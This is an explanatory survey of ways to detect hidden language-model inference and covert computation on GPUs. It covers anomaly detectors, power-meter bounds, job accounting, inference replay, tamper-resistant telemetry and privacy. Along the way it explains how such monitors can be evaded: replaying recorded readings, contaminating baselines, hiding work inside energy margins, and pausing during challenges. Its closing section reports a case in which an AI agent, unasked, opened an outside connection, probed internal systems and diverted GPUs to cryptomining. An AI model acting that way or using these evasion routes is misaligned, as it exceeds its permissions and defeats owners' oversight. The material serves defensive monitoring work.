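*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an anomaly detector that checks individual GPU programs. It records performance counters while trusted programs run, then compares later runs with those recordings. Short marker programs run before and after each GPU operation so that the detector can line up the recordings. In a test of attacks that skipped parts of a neural network, ShadowScope detected 95% of the altered runs on average and wrongly flagged 2% of the normal ones.

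The researchers also tested how other work on the GPU affected the readings, which is more relevant to detecting a hidden model. They ran AlexNet, an image-recognition network, alongside as many as three more copies of it. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity to the original recordings fell only from 0.982 to 0.953. Adding a simple arithmetic program lowered it to 0.897. ShadowScope's threshold for a match is 0.8 on a different similarity measure, so these scores do not show whether it would have raised an alert. They suggest, however, that an extra neural network may be hard to notice when a similar one is running.

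ShadowScope also reads only the counters of programs that run in the same software context as its profiler. An intruder would normally start a separate program, which ShadowScope could detect only by its effect on the trusted program.

*eACGM* (2025) came closer to the problem of detecting an extra program. It made several processes share GPUs and looked for unusual NVML readings, including utilization, memory use and temperature. Its detector was only 65% accurate, and a random forest was 64% accurate. The extra processes simulated a performance problem, not an intruder's language model, but the result suggests that finding one program among several is much harder than classifying a GPU that runs one program at a time.

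Chen and colleagues built a detector called Unveil for cloud companies, which cannot normally look inside their customers' virtual machines. It reads about 400 measurements per server ten times a second, including GPU, processor, network and disk activity, and slows AI work by less than 2%. Three algorithms compare each three-second period with earlier ones, and Unveil flags the period if at least two of them classify it as unusual.

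Unveil looks for faults that slow AI systems, such as poor memory settings or a GPU running at reduced power. When Chen and colleagues introduced such faults, 40% of the periods it flagged matched the pattern of the expected fault. In fault-free tests, Unveil still flagged some periods as unusual, but none matched a known fault.

Unveil treats the first five periods as its baseline. These periods overlap, so they cover only about seven seconds in total. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Unveil may miss a stable problem that was already present. A hidden language model already in GPU memory could therefore become part of the baseline, although a sudden burst of requests might still stand out.

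### CPUs, phones and other AI chips

A small language model can also run on an ordinary processor. At 4 bits per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 GB, so a laptop with 80 GB/s of memory bandwidth could generate at most 20 tokens a second, which is fast enough for a conversation. Here too, the processor would spend much of decode waiting for data.

Performance counters could probably detect this heavy memory traffic, but it might resemble Monero mining, which also reads memory constantly. A language model reads its weights largely in order, while RandomX, Monero's mining algorithm, reads its dataset unpredictably. The processor's prefetchers should therefore help the language model much more than the miner, so prefetching counters might help distinguish the two. This prediction is based on how the programs work, not on experiments.

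There is even less evidence for other hardware. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses readings from NVIDIA GPUs released since 2020, and they list AMD and Huawei GPUs and Google's and Amazon's AI chips as untested. Phones often run neural networks on a separate part of the chip, which NVML does not cover. No published study appears to have tested detection of hidden language-model inference on any of these devices, so a company with mixed hardware would have to collect its own recordings before relying on a detector.

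## Could a monitor tell unauthorized inference from permitted inference?

On a computer that should run no AI, any sign of a language model is suspicious. An unauthorized model is much harder to spot on hardware that also runs approved models, because both do the same kind of calculation. Comparing a server's readings with recordings of its approved work has worked well for detecting hidden training, but nobody appears to have tested it on hidden inference. On a cluster that runs many models, hardware readings are of little use without records of who was supposed to be using each GPU.

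Mining is easier to police than inference because few companies mine. Suppose a company has 1,000 GPUs and a detector that never makes a mistake. If intruders mine on five of the GPUs, the detector raises five alerts, all for unauthorized use. If 600 GPUs run approved models and another five run unauthorized ones, an equally accurate inference detector raises 605 alerts, and fewer than 1% of them are for unauthorized use.

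An intruder may not need to bring a model, because someone with a stolen password can send prompts to the company's own. The GPU then does its normal work, so no hardware reading could reveal the intrusion. The company would have to notice requests from an unfamiliar network address, requests at an odd hour or an unusual number of requests from one account.

### How much evidence is enough?

| Machine | Evidence that would suffice | What it could still miss |
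|---|---|---|
| Should run no AI | A process that has loaded a language model and computes when requests arrive | A model inside an approved application |
| Should run one known model | Readings that depart from recordings of that model, plus a process or weight file that does not belong to it | Unauthorized prompts to the approved model |
| Shared cluster running many models | GPU activity that no scheduled job, user or request explains | An approved user running an unapproved model in an ordinary job |

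Hardware readings can show which office PCs or rendering servers to inspect, but they can't prove that one is running unauthorized inference. Finding a runtime, a weight file and incoming requests together on such a machine comes close to proof, because nobody has permission to run a model there.

On a server with one approved model, a monitor can also make a simpler check. If the approved runtime always holds 60 GB of GPU memory and the total rises to 65 GB, something else has probably loaded. The administrator also knows which weight file and runtime version to expect.

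### Comparing a server with recordings of its approved work

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) considered how an inspector could check that a data center was not secretly training a large model. They thought an operator could easily fool a general classifier, for example by slowing training by 20% so that it looked like inference. They suggested that the inspector watch the approved program run, record its power draw, and later check that the power still matched the recording. Hidden work would then have to match the power draw of one particular program, which is harder than not resembling training.

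In November 2026, Kimpson published what seems to be the first test of this idea with a sensor outside the chip. It works as follows:

1. A probe clamped around an NVIDIA H200's power cable records the current about 200,000 times a second.
2. Software divides the recording into five-second windows and describes each with 25 numbers, which capture how the current fluctuates but not how large it is.
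3. A one-class detector called an isolation forest learns from windows of the declared work, which consists of idling, prefill and decode. It repeatedly splits the data at random. An unusual window ends up on its own after only a few splits, which gives it a high score.
4. Separate recordings of idling and decode set the threshold, at the score that 95% of their windows fall below.
5. The monitor examines a new window every second and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

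Kimpson hid 188 training episodes, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, within declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. However, an alarm was already on when training began in 47 of the episodes. In separate recordings, training and inference ran side by side as two programs, and the detector flagged every window.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but 28.5 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no alarms during those 28.5 minutes of decode, though a test that short is compatible with a true rate of up to about six an hour. The test also included no prefill, so the false-alarm rate on a busy server could be much higher than one in 8.8 hours.

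The experiment's conditions were also very different from those of a hidden chatbot. It used one GPU and one model with 168 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of an 8-billion-parameter model. More importantly, the hidden work was always training, which differs from the declared work much more than running a second language model would.

An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. When Kimpson ran programs unrelated to AI, the monitor was correctly in alarm 99.8% of the time. The scores for these programs overlapped with those for training, so an administrator could not tell from the score which kind of work had caused the alarm, and would still have to find the process responsible.

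### Can the readings separate one kind of inference from another?

In Kimpson's results, the detector flagged every window of prefill when it was trained only on other declared work, even though the same model was running. This is encouraging because it shows the detector can distinguish two phases of inference that load the GPU differently. When prefill was included in the training data, the detector flagged one window in 170, but this was an easy test because it had been trained on those same windows.

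This sensitivity could also cause false alarms when prompts grow longer, more users arrive or administrators update the software. Kimpson did not test how many recordings a server with varied use would need.

Different models can leave different traces. *PAGE404* (2026) identified which of 20 language models was running, with 72% accuracy across two cloud providers. *Energon* (2025) inferred architectural details from GPU power and heat, and Xiao, Feng and colleagues inferred them from electromagnetic emissions several meters away. But recognizing a model is easier than detecting a second one while an approved model keeps the GPU busy.

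Kimpson's detector had little room for error even when detecting training. Its threshold was 0.629. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while honest training, training run beside inference, and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The hidden run closest to declared work never scored below 0.658. If an unauthorized model's decode resembled the approved model's more closely than training did, its score could easily fall below the threshold.

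The recordings also need to span several days. Over five days, the full detector flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows, each at the start of a run. When Kimpson instead used about four minutes from a single run, the detector flagged 29% of decode on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. Idling was less predictable than decode, with the full detector flagging 0.1% of idle windows on one day and 9% on the next.

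### When the recordings are wrong

The detector depends on two sets of recordings, one that teaches it what declared work looks like and one that sets the threshold. Kimpson deliberately left work out of them or added training to them:

| Fault in the recordings | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Only decode in either set | Flagged whenever it ran beside inference | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
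| Only decode in the learning set, decode and idling in the threshold set | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
| About 5% training in the threshold set | Hardest hidden run missed | Flagged less often |
| 7% training in the learning set | Ordinary full training missed | No increase in flags |

Kimpson calls the first kind of failure loud, because the inspector can tell from the constant alarms that something is wrong. The others are silent. In the second row, the detector had not been trained on idling, so it gave idling high scores. Those scores raised the threshold so far that hidden training fell below it, and the monitor went quiet, as a working monitor would if there were nothing to detect.

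A little contamination of the threshold set can cause a silent failure. Adding 18 training windows to the 340 already in the set hid one of the runs in which training and inference shared the GPU. The threshold is set so that the highest-scoring 5% of windows in the set exceed it, so once training windows make up that 5%, the threshold falls among the training scores.

A defender can test for this by running some forbidden work and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training, while the one that had missed all 188 episodes flagged 0.17%. But when training made up 5% of the threshold set, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training and missed the better-hidden run. The test therefore has to resemble what the defender is worried about, which for unauthorized inference would mean running a second, small language model beside the approved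 one.

If an intruder is already running a model when the company makes its recordings, the recordings would include that model's activity, as Unveil's baseline could. The safest time to record is just after rebuilding the server from trusted software, while nobody else can use it.

### How much hidden work can a power reading miss?

A company could also check how much computation took place, whatever its type. If it knows how much energy the approved work should have used, any excess might come from hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation could escape this check. It assumes an accurate meter and an operator who did the declared work but controls everything else about the GPU.

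Over a given period, the GPU uses this much energy:

*E* = *r* × *C* + *q* × *H* + *O*

- *E* is the total energy, which the meter measures.
- *C* is the number of declared operations, such as multiplications and additions.
- *r* is the average energy per declared operation, somewhere between *r*₁ and *r*₂.
- *H* is the number of hidden operations.
- *q* is the average energy per hidden operation, which is at least *q*₁.
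- *O* is the overhead, or the energy for everything except the operations, somewhere between *O*₁ and *O*₂.

The energy per operation varies because larger number formats and higher voltages use more of it. The numbers themselves matter too, since multiplying by zero switches fewer transistors. A meter on the power cable shows none of this, so the inspector has to accept any total that honest work could have produced:

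*E* ≤ *r*₂ × *C* + *O*₂

The operator can hide the most when the declared work, the overhead and the hidden operations all use as little energy as possible. Putting *r*₁, *O*₁ and *q*₁ into the first formula and solving for *H* gives

*H* ≤ [(*r*₂ − *r*₁) × *C* + (*O*₂ − *O*₁)] ÷ *q*₁

Kimpson and colleagues express the answer as a share of the GPU's capacity. Let *M* be the number of operations the GPU could complete in the period at its peak speed for the declared number format, and let *h* = *C* ÷ *M* be the share that the declared work uses. The largest possible value of *H* ÷ *M*, called β, is then

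energy limit on β = [*h* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁) + (*O*₂ − *O*₁) ÷ *M*] ÷ *q*₁

Hidden work also needs time on the GPU. The declared work takes up at least a share *h* of the period, which leaves 1 − *h*. If the hidden work uses a number format that runs γ times as fast, the time limit is

time limit on β = γ × (1 − *h*)

The bound is whichever limit is smaller. For an NVIDIA A100 doing declared work with 16-bit numbers, Kimpson and colleagues measured 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and an overhead that varied by 41.2 watts. Hidden operations on 8-bit numbers cost as little as 0.51 picojoules and can run twice as fast. Suppose the declared work uses a quarter of the GPU's capacity for one second:

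1. The A100's peak is 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the declared work is 78 trillion operations.
2. That work could honestly use anything from 86 to 171 joules, a difference of 85 joules.
3. The overhead adds another 41 joules of uncertainty, for a total of 126.
4. At 0.51 picojoules each, 126 joules is enough for about 247 trillion hidden operations.
5. Dividing by 312 trillion gives β = 0.79. The time limit is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, so energy is the tighter limit.

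The meter could therefore miss three times as much work as the operator declared. The worst case is when declared work uses 42% of capacity, where both limits equal 1.16. The limits can exceed 1 because the hidden operations run faster than the declared ones.

This bound assumes that the operator can reach all the most favorable values at once, which may be impossible. Kimpson and colleagues therefore ran real schedules on an A100. They compared an honest run with one that did the same declared work using less energy and used the saved energy for hidden operations. With declared work at about 0.22 of capacity, the hidden work reached 0.41 of capacity without using more energy than the honest run. The true worst case for this GPU thus lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

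More information brings the bound down:

| What the inspector also knows or assumes | Bound on β |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from running it again | 0.34 |
| The hidden work is as costly as two real language-model calculations, instead of multiplying zeros | 0.071 |
| The GPU was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold card | 0.059 |

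Each row also assumes the conditions in the rows above it. Rerunning the work helps only if the inspector knows the GPU's clock speed; otherwise the bound stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of confirming the clock speed from outside is ready for use. They also assumed, without measuring it, that the energy per operation on the inspector's hardware would differ by only 0.05 picojoules. All the measurements came from the built-in energy counters on A100s, and there is no version of the bound yet for a building full of GPUs.

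Even under the strictest bound, an occasionally used language model could go undetected. On an A100 that is half busy with declared work, those conditions leave about 39 watts unexplained on average. A hidden model that added 200 watts while answering could run about a fifth of the time without exceeding that. The calculation uses only total energy, so it averages out short bursts. A monitor that tracked power from moment to moment could probably do better.

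### Accounting for GPU time

A shared cluster already has records that a power meter can't provide. The scheduler, which assigns jobs to GPUs, logs who reserved each GPU and when. The model server logs the requests it answered, and NVML reports when each GPU was busy. An operator can use these records, without a classifier, to find any GPU that was busy while the scheduler listed it as free, and that activity needs an explanation.

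*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a similar audit for cloud companies, which would calculate each customer's use from allocation logs, bills and usage readings:

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

If the provider can't measure utilization, the proposal allows it to assume a typical value. This assumption may be good enough to find a customer who rents thousands of chips, but it is too rough to find one small model among many.

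Comparing GPU time with served requests has the same problem. Suppose a company uses H100s to run an 8-billion-parameter model that answers a million requests, each with a 1,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer. At two operations per parameter for each token, that takes about 2.1 × 10^19 operations. If the GPUs achieve 10% of their peak speed, the requests account for 58 hours of GPU time. At 6%, they account for 97 hours. If the GPUs were busy for 100 hours, the 42 hours beyond the first estimate could be unauthorized work, or the server could just be running less efficiently.

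Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, report that utilization can range from below 1% to about 90%. They describe three ways to do the accounting:

- Count the hours and assume that the declared work ran efficiently. An honest but inefficient operator may then be unable to explain all the hours.
- Estimate the number of operations from power. This is simpler for inference than for training, which often repeats calculations to save memory, but the energy per operation is still uncertain.
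- Check that each hour's readings match those expected from a declared job. An operator might be able to finish the job in less time while imitating its usual readings, and use the time saved for something else.

A company can measure its own server's normal efficiency, which narrows the first estimate considerably. A sudden drop from the usual 10,000 requests per GPU-hour to 7,000 for the same model shows that something has changed. Accounting is therefore better at finding heavy unauthorized use than light use. A hidden model that answers 100 prompts a day and takes 1.4 seconds for each needs only 140 seconds of GPU time, or 0.02% of a day's capacity on an eight-GPU server. Its weights would be easier to notice than its computing, since they normally stay in memory all day.

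Even perfect records of jobs and GPU hours would not reveal that an employee reserved a GPU for an approved project and ran a different model on it, because the scheduler would show a valid job and the hours would match. Someone would have to check what the job loaded or produced.

Measuring the whole cluster's power would not fill this gap. In their data-center simulation, Kimpson and colleagues modeled inference without a regular power pattern, because the group of conversations a server handles changes at every step. Running inference on one more model would add to this irregular background power use.

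### Re-running recorded inference

If a server keeps its prompts and answers, an auditor can rerun some of the prompts on the approved model and check that the results match. But the same model often gives slightly different numbers when rerun, because computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 gives 1,000, because each step rounds down, while adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. GPUs split long sums into parts, and the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software and the batch size, which is the number of conversations processed together.

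Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these differences are usually predictable. An auditor can reproduce every bit if the server records:

- the model of GPU
- the exact weights
- how the model was divided among GPUs
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

The main exceptions were a few programs for compressed models, in which the order of addition depends on which part of the GPU finishes first. The auditor doesn't need the same GPU, because Cankaya wrote software that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. It exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values tested in one attention block of a 4-billion-parameter model.

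Comparing exact numerical results could expose some unauthorized inference. If someone adds a prompt to a batch and leaves it out of the records, the results for the other prompts may differ in their last digits from what the recorded batch size would produce. The comparison could reveal that the recorded batch size was wrong but not what the added prompt contained, because only the number of conversations in the batch affected the results.

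An extra prompt doesn't always produce this signal. During prefill, batch size stopped affecting the results once prompts were longer than about 4,000 tokens, and Cankaya cites an average prompt length of 5,400 tokens on one large service. During decode, neighboring batch sizes such as four and five sometimes gave identical results, though this became rarer as conversations grew longer. Some newer software, including DeepSeek-V4's, is designed to give the same result for every batch size, so an extra prompt doesn't change the answers.

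An auditor needs to re-run only a sample. If a share *p* of the records is false and the auditor checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 0.1% of records are false, checking 3,200 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya estimates that this would keep about three server processors busy for a day, not counting the work of imitating the GPU's rounding, which would multiply the total by at least ten. But the 3,200 records in that estimate come from 50 batches of 64. If the false records are clustered in 0.1% of the batches, checking 50 batches gives only about a 5% chance of finding one.

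Approximate checks need less detailed records. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) compare each token with what a trusted copy of the model would have produced from the same random seed. Within 300 tokens, they could almost perfectly identify a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows how to identify the GPU and the inference software from prompts and answers alone. Both methods could help reveal that a job had used a different model or machine from the one in its records.

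All these methods start from recorded answers, so they would miss a separate program whose prompts nobody logged. Re-running can confirm what the recorded work was, and accounting can then show whether that work explains the GPU's time. Keeping the records creates a privacy risk, since prompts may contain medical or confidential information. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them adds about 0.01% to the cost of inference.

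Recording network traffic could make it harder to leave prompts out of the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that computes a hash of everything entering or leaving a data center. If an auditor later asks about some of the traffic, the operator must produce data that match the hash and show which declared work the data came from. An intruder could still run a model inside the building, but would have trouble getting the answers out unnoticed. The design depends on physical monitoring to ensure that no other connection exists, and the researchers have not yet built it.

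## Can the readings be trusted if the intruder controls the machine?

An intruder with administrator rights can falsify most of what a computer reports about itself. Readings taken from outside the operating system are harder to falsify, but they usually reveal less about which program is running. A company looking for an intruder can use both kinds of reading, because it still controls the building, the network and the power supply. An inspector who suspects the company itself has much less to rely on.

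### Five places to take a reading

The table starts with the readings that an intruder can most easily reach:

| Source of the reading | What an intruder with administrator rights could do | What it can still show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program on the machine, such as an EDR agent | Stop it or feed it false figures | Missing reports, which are a warning in themselves | Software on every machine |
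| The operating system's kernel | Load code that hides processes or changes counts | Anything the intruder forgot to change | High privileges and a risk of crashes |
| The host beneath a virtual machine | Very little without breaking out of the virtual machine | Memory, disk contents and processor counts | Access to customers' data |
| The server's management controller | Attack the controller's own software | Power use, even if the operating system is lying | A separate network and regular updates |
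| An external power meter or probe | Change the work, but not the measurement | Total current or power | Equipment and physical access |

A GPU reading passes from the chip to the driver, then to NVML and then to the monitoring program. The SANSAR miner replaced NVML, so an ordinary monitor would have received false figures while the GPU was working hard. A monitor in the kernel could bypass the false library, but an intruder with administrator rights can often replace the driver or load other code into the kernel.

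An intruder must take more care to hide a process from the kernel's own records. The kernel keeps a list of processes, which monitoring tools read, and a queue of processes waiting for processor time. If an intruder removes a miner from the list but not the queue, the miner keeps running, but the two records no longer match. A defender can check for this mismatch, preferably from outside the virtual machine.

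### Scanning virtual machines from the host

Google Cloud has built a scanner, Virtual Machine Threat Detection, into its hypervisor. Peacock's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* presents it as the first of its kind from a major cloud provider. The hypervisor can read a virtual machine's memory directly, without pausing the machine or requiring the customer to install an agent.

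The scanner compares hashes of running programs' memory with those of known mining software, and it searches memory for patterns such as the constants used in proof of work. A rewritten miner might evade the hash comparison but still be caught by the pattern search. Google also uses application names, each process's processor use, performance counters and information about the machine code that has run. To find kernel rootkits, which hide an intruder's activity, the scanner compares the kernel's code with the expected version and looks for processes that are in the scheduler's run queue but not in the process list.

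Google's scanner checks each machine's memory when the machine is created and every 30 minutes afterward. A miner that runs all day is present for 48 scans, but a program that runs for three minutes has about a 10% chance of being present for one. A language model that an intruder loaded briefly for a single job could be missed in the same way. A model that stayed in memory would be easier to find, but Google's listed detections cover mining, rootkits and other malware, not unauthorized AI.

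Google does not mention GPU readings either. GPU mining still needs a program on the main processor to send work to the GPU, so the memory scan might catch that program. The mining scanner mainly covers Linux and does not support Arm processors or Confidential VMs, which encrypt their memory so that the host can't read it. Google does not appear to have published detection or false-positive rates.

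An intruder inside the virtual machine cannot simply switch the scanner off. But the customer can disable the service from the cloud account, so an intruder who stole an account with permission to do this could disable it too.

### Management controllers and power meters

According to NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, NVIDIA's power-management software collects power and performance readings from its DGX servers through their management controllers. It can also set power limits for individual components, including GPUs. An operator could therefore check a suspicious server and slow it down without relying on the operating system that the intruder controls.

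The controller is also a small computer, and its software can have flaws. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, a widely used type of controller software, that let attackers bypass the login remotely. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* reports that in June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers were exploiting, the first on the list in a management controller. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives July 16, three weeks after the listing, as the deadline for applying a fix or taking other action. On many servers, an administrator can also reach the controller through an internal connection, so the owner needs to restrict that route too.

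An external meter does not rely on the server's software. In Kimpson's experiment, the operator could run anything on the GPU but could not touch the inspector's current probe. The operator could still try to disguise the work, though this usually slows it down. Such probes have identified AI training with high accuracy on a single GPU, but a large data center would need many of them.

Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an inspector would also need physical access, probably continuous monitoring on site, and a way to stop anyone from tampering with the probe. A company checking its own servers already owns the building, so it can avoid most of these difficulties.

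Even a basic power meter can expose false readings. Suppose a server normally draws 800 watts when its eight GPUs are idle. If NVML reports all eight as idle while the meter shows 1,100 watts, either another component is drawing the extra 300 watts or some of the readings are false.

### What trustworthy GPU readings would need

Gargiulo and Kulp note that an operator could record the readings from permitted work and replay them while running something else. Improving the classifier does not solve this problem of false readings, because it would correctly label the recording and miss the hidden work.

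Rahman and Tajdari, whose own classifier depends on NVML, say a deployed system would need three protections:

- **A protected path for the readings.** The monitor has to get them from a part of the GPU or its firmware that an administrator can't alter.
- **Signed messages.** The GPU signs each message with a secret key stored in the hardware, so that nobody can change the readings on their way to the inspector.
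- **Attestation of the monitoring software.** The inspector needs proof that the monitor is the approved program and not a copy that labels everything as inference.

A signature alone doesn't prevent replay, because yesterday's message still has a valid signature. The inspector can solve this by sending a new random number with each request and requiring the GPU to include it in the signed answer. An old answer would contain the wrong number. The protected path is still needed, because an intruder who can change the readings before the GPU signs them can get a valid signature on false readings.

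NVIDIA now offers part of this in Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring data-center GPUs. A program on each server sends readings of power, temperature, utilization and other activity to NVIDIA's cloud service. The GPU also provides signed evidence of its identity and configuration, which NVIDIA compares with the expected values. These integrity checks run daily or on demand.

NVIDIA describes signatures only for the integrity evidence, not for the power and utilization readings. A genuine GPU with approved firmware could therefore pass the integrity check while an intruder altered the readings on the server. The check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on older Hopper GPUs, such as the H100 and H200.

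The service is also designed for a cooperative owner. NVIDIA describes it as opt-in and installed by the customer. One of its custom alerts flags underused GPUs, which helps a company avoid wasting expensive equipment, but a company looking for unauthorized use would also want alerts for GPUs that are busy when they should be idle.

### Testing the GPU with timed challenges

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid trusting the GPU's readings at all. They note that researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors and have demonstrated a low-cost attack on NVIDIA's confidential computing, which is meant to protect data from the server's owner.

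Their alternative is to give the GPU a problem and time the answer. If another program is using the same circuits or memory, the answer should arrive later. The challenger checks that the answer is correct, so the GPU can't just reply quickly with a guess. They tested four kinds of problem:

| Problem | What competing work affects | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Find an input whose hash meets a target | General computing and memory | Solving times vary widely |
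| Repeatedly square a large number | General computing | Constant extra work |
| Solve a puzzle based on large matrix multiplications | Tensor cores | High power use |
| Compute hashes from a large block of data stored on the GPU | GPU memory | Takes up much of the memory |

The hash puzzle works like mining, so the time to solve it once depends heavily on luck, and the typical variation is as large as the average. The challenger would need to average about 100 answers to reduce the variation to 10%, which would make a 20% slowdown noticeable. Repeated squaring takes a much more predictable amount of time because each step depends on the previous result.

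Monfared and colleagues ran the challenges alongside language-model inference, so their results are more relevant to unauthorized inference than most studies of training are. On an NVIDIA T4, a model using about 9 GB of memory delayed the hash puzzle more than one using 2 GB. On an H100, larger models also delayed the matrix puzzle more.

For the memory test, they placed a 60 GB block of random data on the H100 and asked for a calculation that used it. If the data had moved to the server's main memory, the GPU had to fetch it over a slower connection:

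extra time ≈ data fetched ÷ speed of the connection

Fetching 10 GB at 50 GB a second, for example, would add about 0.2 seconds. In the experiment, moving the block off the GPU delayed the answer by more than 0.35 seconds. A 72-billion-parameter language model left too little room for the block and caused a visible delay.

Smaller models might escape this test. An 80 GB H100 has about 20 GB left after storing the block, enough for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight. A larger block would leave less room for both an intruder and the owner's work, so the method seems best suited to GPUs that should be idle.

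An intruder might defeat the other three tests by pausing the hidden work whenever a challenge arrives. The memory test has an advantage here because a paused model still takes up memory. It also used little extra power and barely slowed permitted inference, because its challenges came at random times, up to two minutes apart. The other tests ran continuously and slowed inference noticeably.

None of the tests can identify the program causing a delay. Monfared and colleagues did not set alarm thresholds or measure error rates, so it is unclear how often a harmless program would cause an alert. An owner could also use a second GPU of the same model to answer the challenges. The researchers accept this as a limit of the design.

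### A thief or a dishonest owner?

Rahman and Tajdari consider two people who might hide training, a cloud customer and the operator of the hardware. Adding a thief gives three situations:

| Who is hiding the work | What that person controls | Who could investigate | What the investigator can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief on a company's server | Some or all of the server's software | The company | Network records, power meters and a well-protected management controller |
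| A cloud customer | The rented virtual machine | The cloud provider | The same, plus the host |
| The hardware's owner | All the software, the network and the building | An outside inspector | The inspector's own equipment and properly protected hardware |

Most studies of AI monitoring focus on cheating by the machine's owner. In Kimpson's study, for example, the operator might corrupt the inspector's recordings of permitted work, whereas a company looking for a thief can make those recordings itself. The company can also install a meter without negotiating a treaty, and the thief may never learn that the meter exists.

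The owner can prepare much more thoroughly, because someone with the same kind of GPU and probe could test disguises in private until one worked. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to beat the detector, so the experiment's perfect detection of hidden training may not hold against an owner who does.

EDR is useful against a thief, but its records are weak evidence against an owner who administers it and can delete them. A dishonest employee falls in between, depending on their access. A researcher who misuses a GPU server may have no access to the power meters, while a data-center administrator may control both the server and the meters.

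### Privacy and the incentive to look

The most informative scans are also the most intrusive, because a virtual machine's memory can contain passwords, medical records or a company's source code. Google says that automated systems process this data and that the service analyzes only what it needs to detect threats. A customer who doesn't want the host to read its memory can choose a Confidential VM, but loses the mining scan.

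NVML readings reveal much less, which is why Rahman and Tajdari call them privacy-preserving. Detailed physical measurements could expose more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used side channels to recover neural networks' designs, weights and even users' text. Inspections may therefore need limits on how often a probe takes readings and how long they are kept.

McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Penrose*, designed a way to collect GPU performance data without exposing individual users. Each computer encrypts its counts, and a server combines them using this property:

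encrypted(*a*) × encrypted(*b*) = encrypted(*a* + *b*)

The server can therefore calculate an encrypted total without learning *a* or *b*, and only the chip designer can decrypt the total. In a simulation of 100,000 GPUs, the system slowed programs by 0.045% on average. The system is much less useful for finding intruders, because combining the data hides which computer behaved unusually. It also assumes that everyone follows the rules, which an intruder would not.

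Detection also requires someone with an incentive to look. A company that owns its servers has one because it pays for the stolen electricity, but a cloud provider may earn money when an intruder uses a customer's account. Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* reduces this conflict of interest by offering eligible customers up to $1 million in credits a year if Google fails to warn them about mining.

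To qualify for the offer, customers must follow Google's security recommendations and apply within 30 days of the start of the attack. A warning about leaked login details counts as notification, even if Google never finds the miner. The program covers only mining, so a customer whose intruder ran a language model would not qualify.

### An AI agent that reportedly mined cryptocurrency

A case at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, shows how an ordinary network firewall can catch misuse of GPUs. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the development of ROME, an AI model that can use software tools and run code. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the development team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptomining.

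The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations kept returning. They then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their system readings and the AI agent's logs, and found that the traffic came at times when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had also opened a connection that could let an outside computer into the system, and had diverted GPU capacity to mining. According to the paper, nobody had asked for any of this and the tasks did not require it.

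The first alert came from the firewall, and the paper does not mention any alarm from GPU readings. Heavy GPU use would have looked normal on a training server. System readings became useful once the researchers knew what time to investigate, and they used the agent's logs to connect the activity to particular actions.

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) presented the behavior as ROME's, but the paper is less clear about which model was responsible. It attributes the behavior to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, but describes it in a section about collecting training data, for which the team also used other models. It does not report how many GPUs were mining, for how long or for which currency, so outsiders can't judge how much computing power was diverted.

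The firewall might be less useful against unauthorized inference. A miner has to communicate with a pool or a cryptocurrency network to earn money, but an agent that secretly ran a second language model on the same server could use the answers there without sending any unusual traffic.
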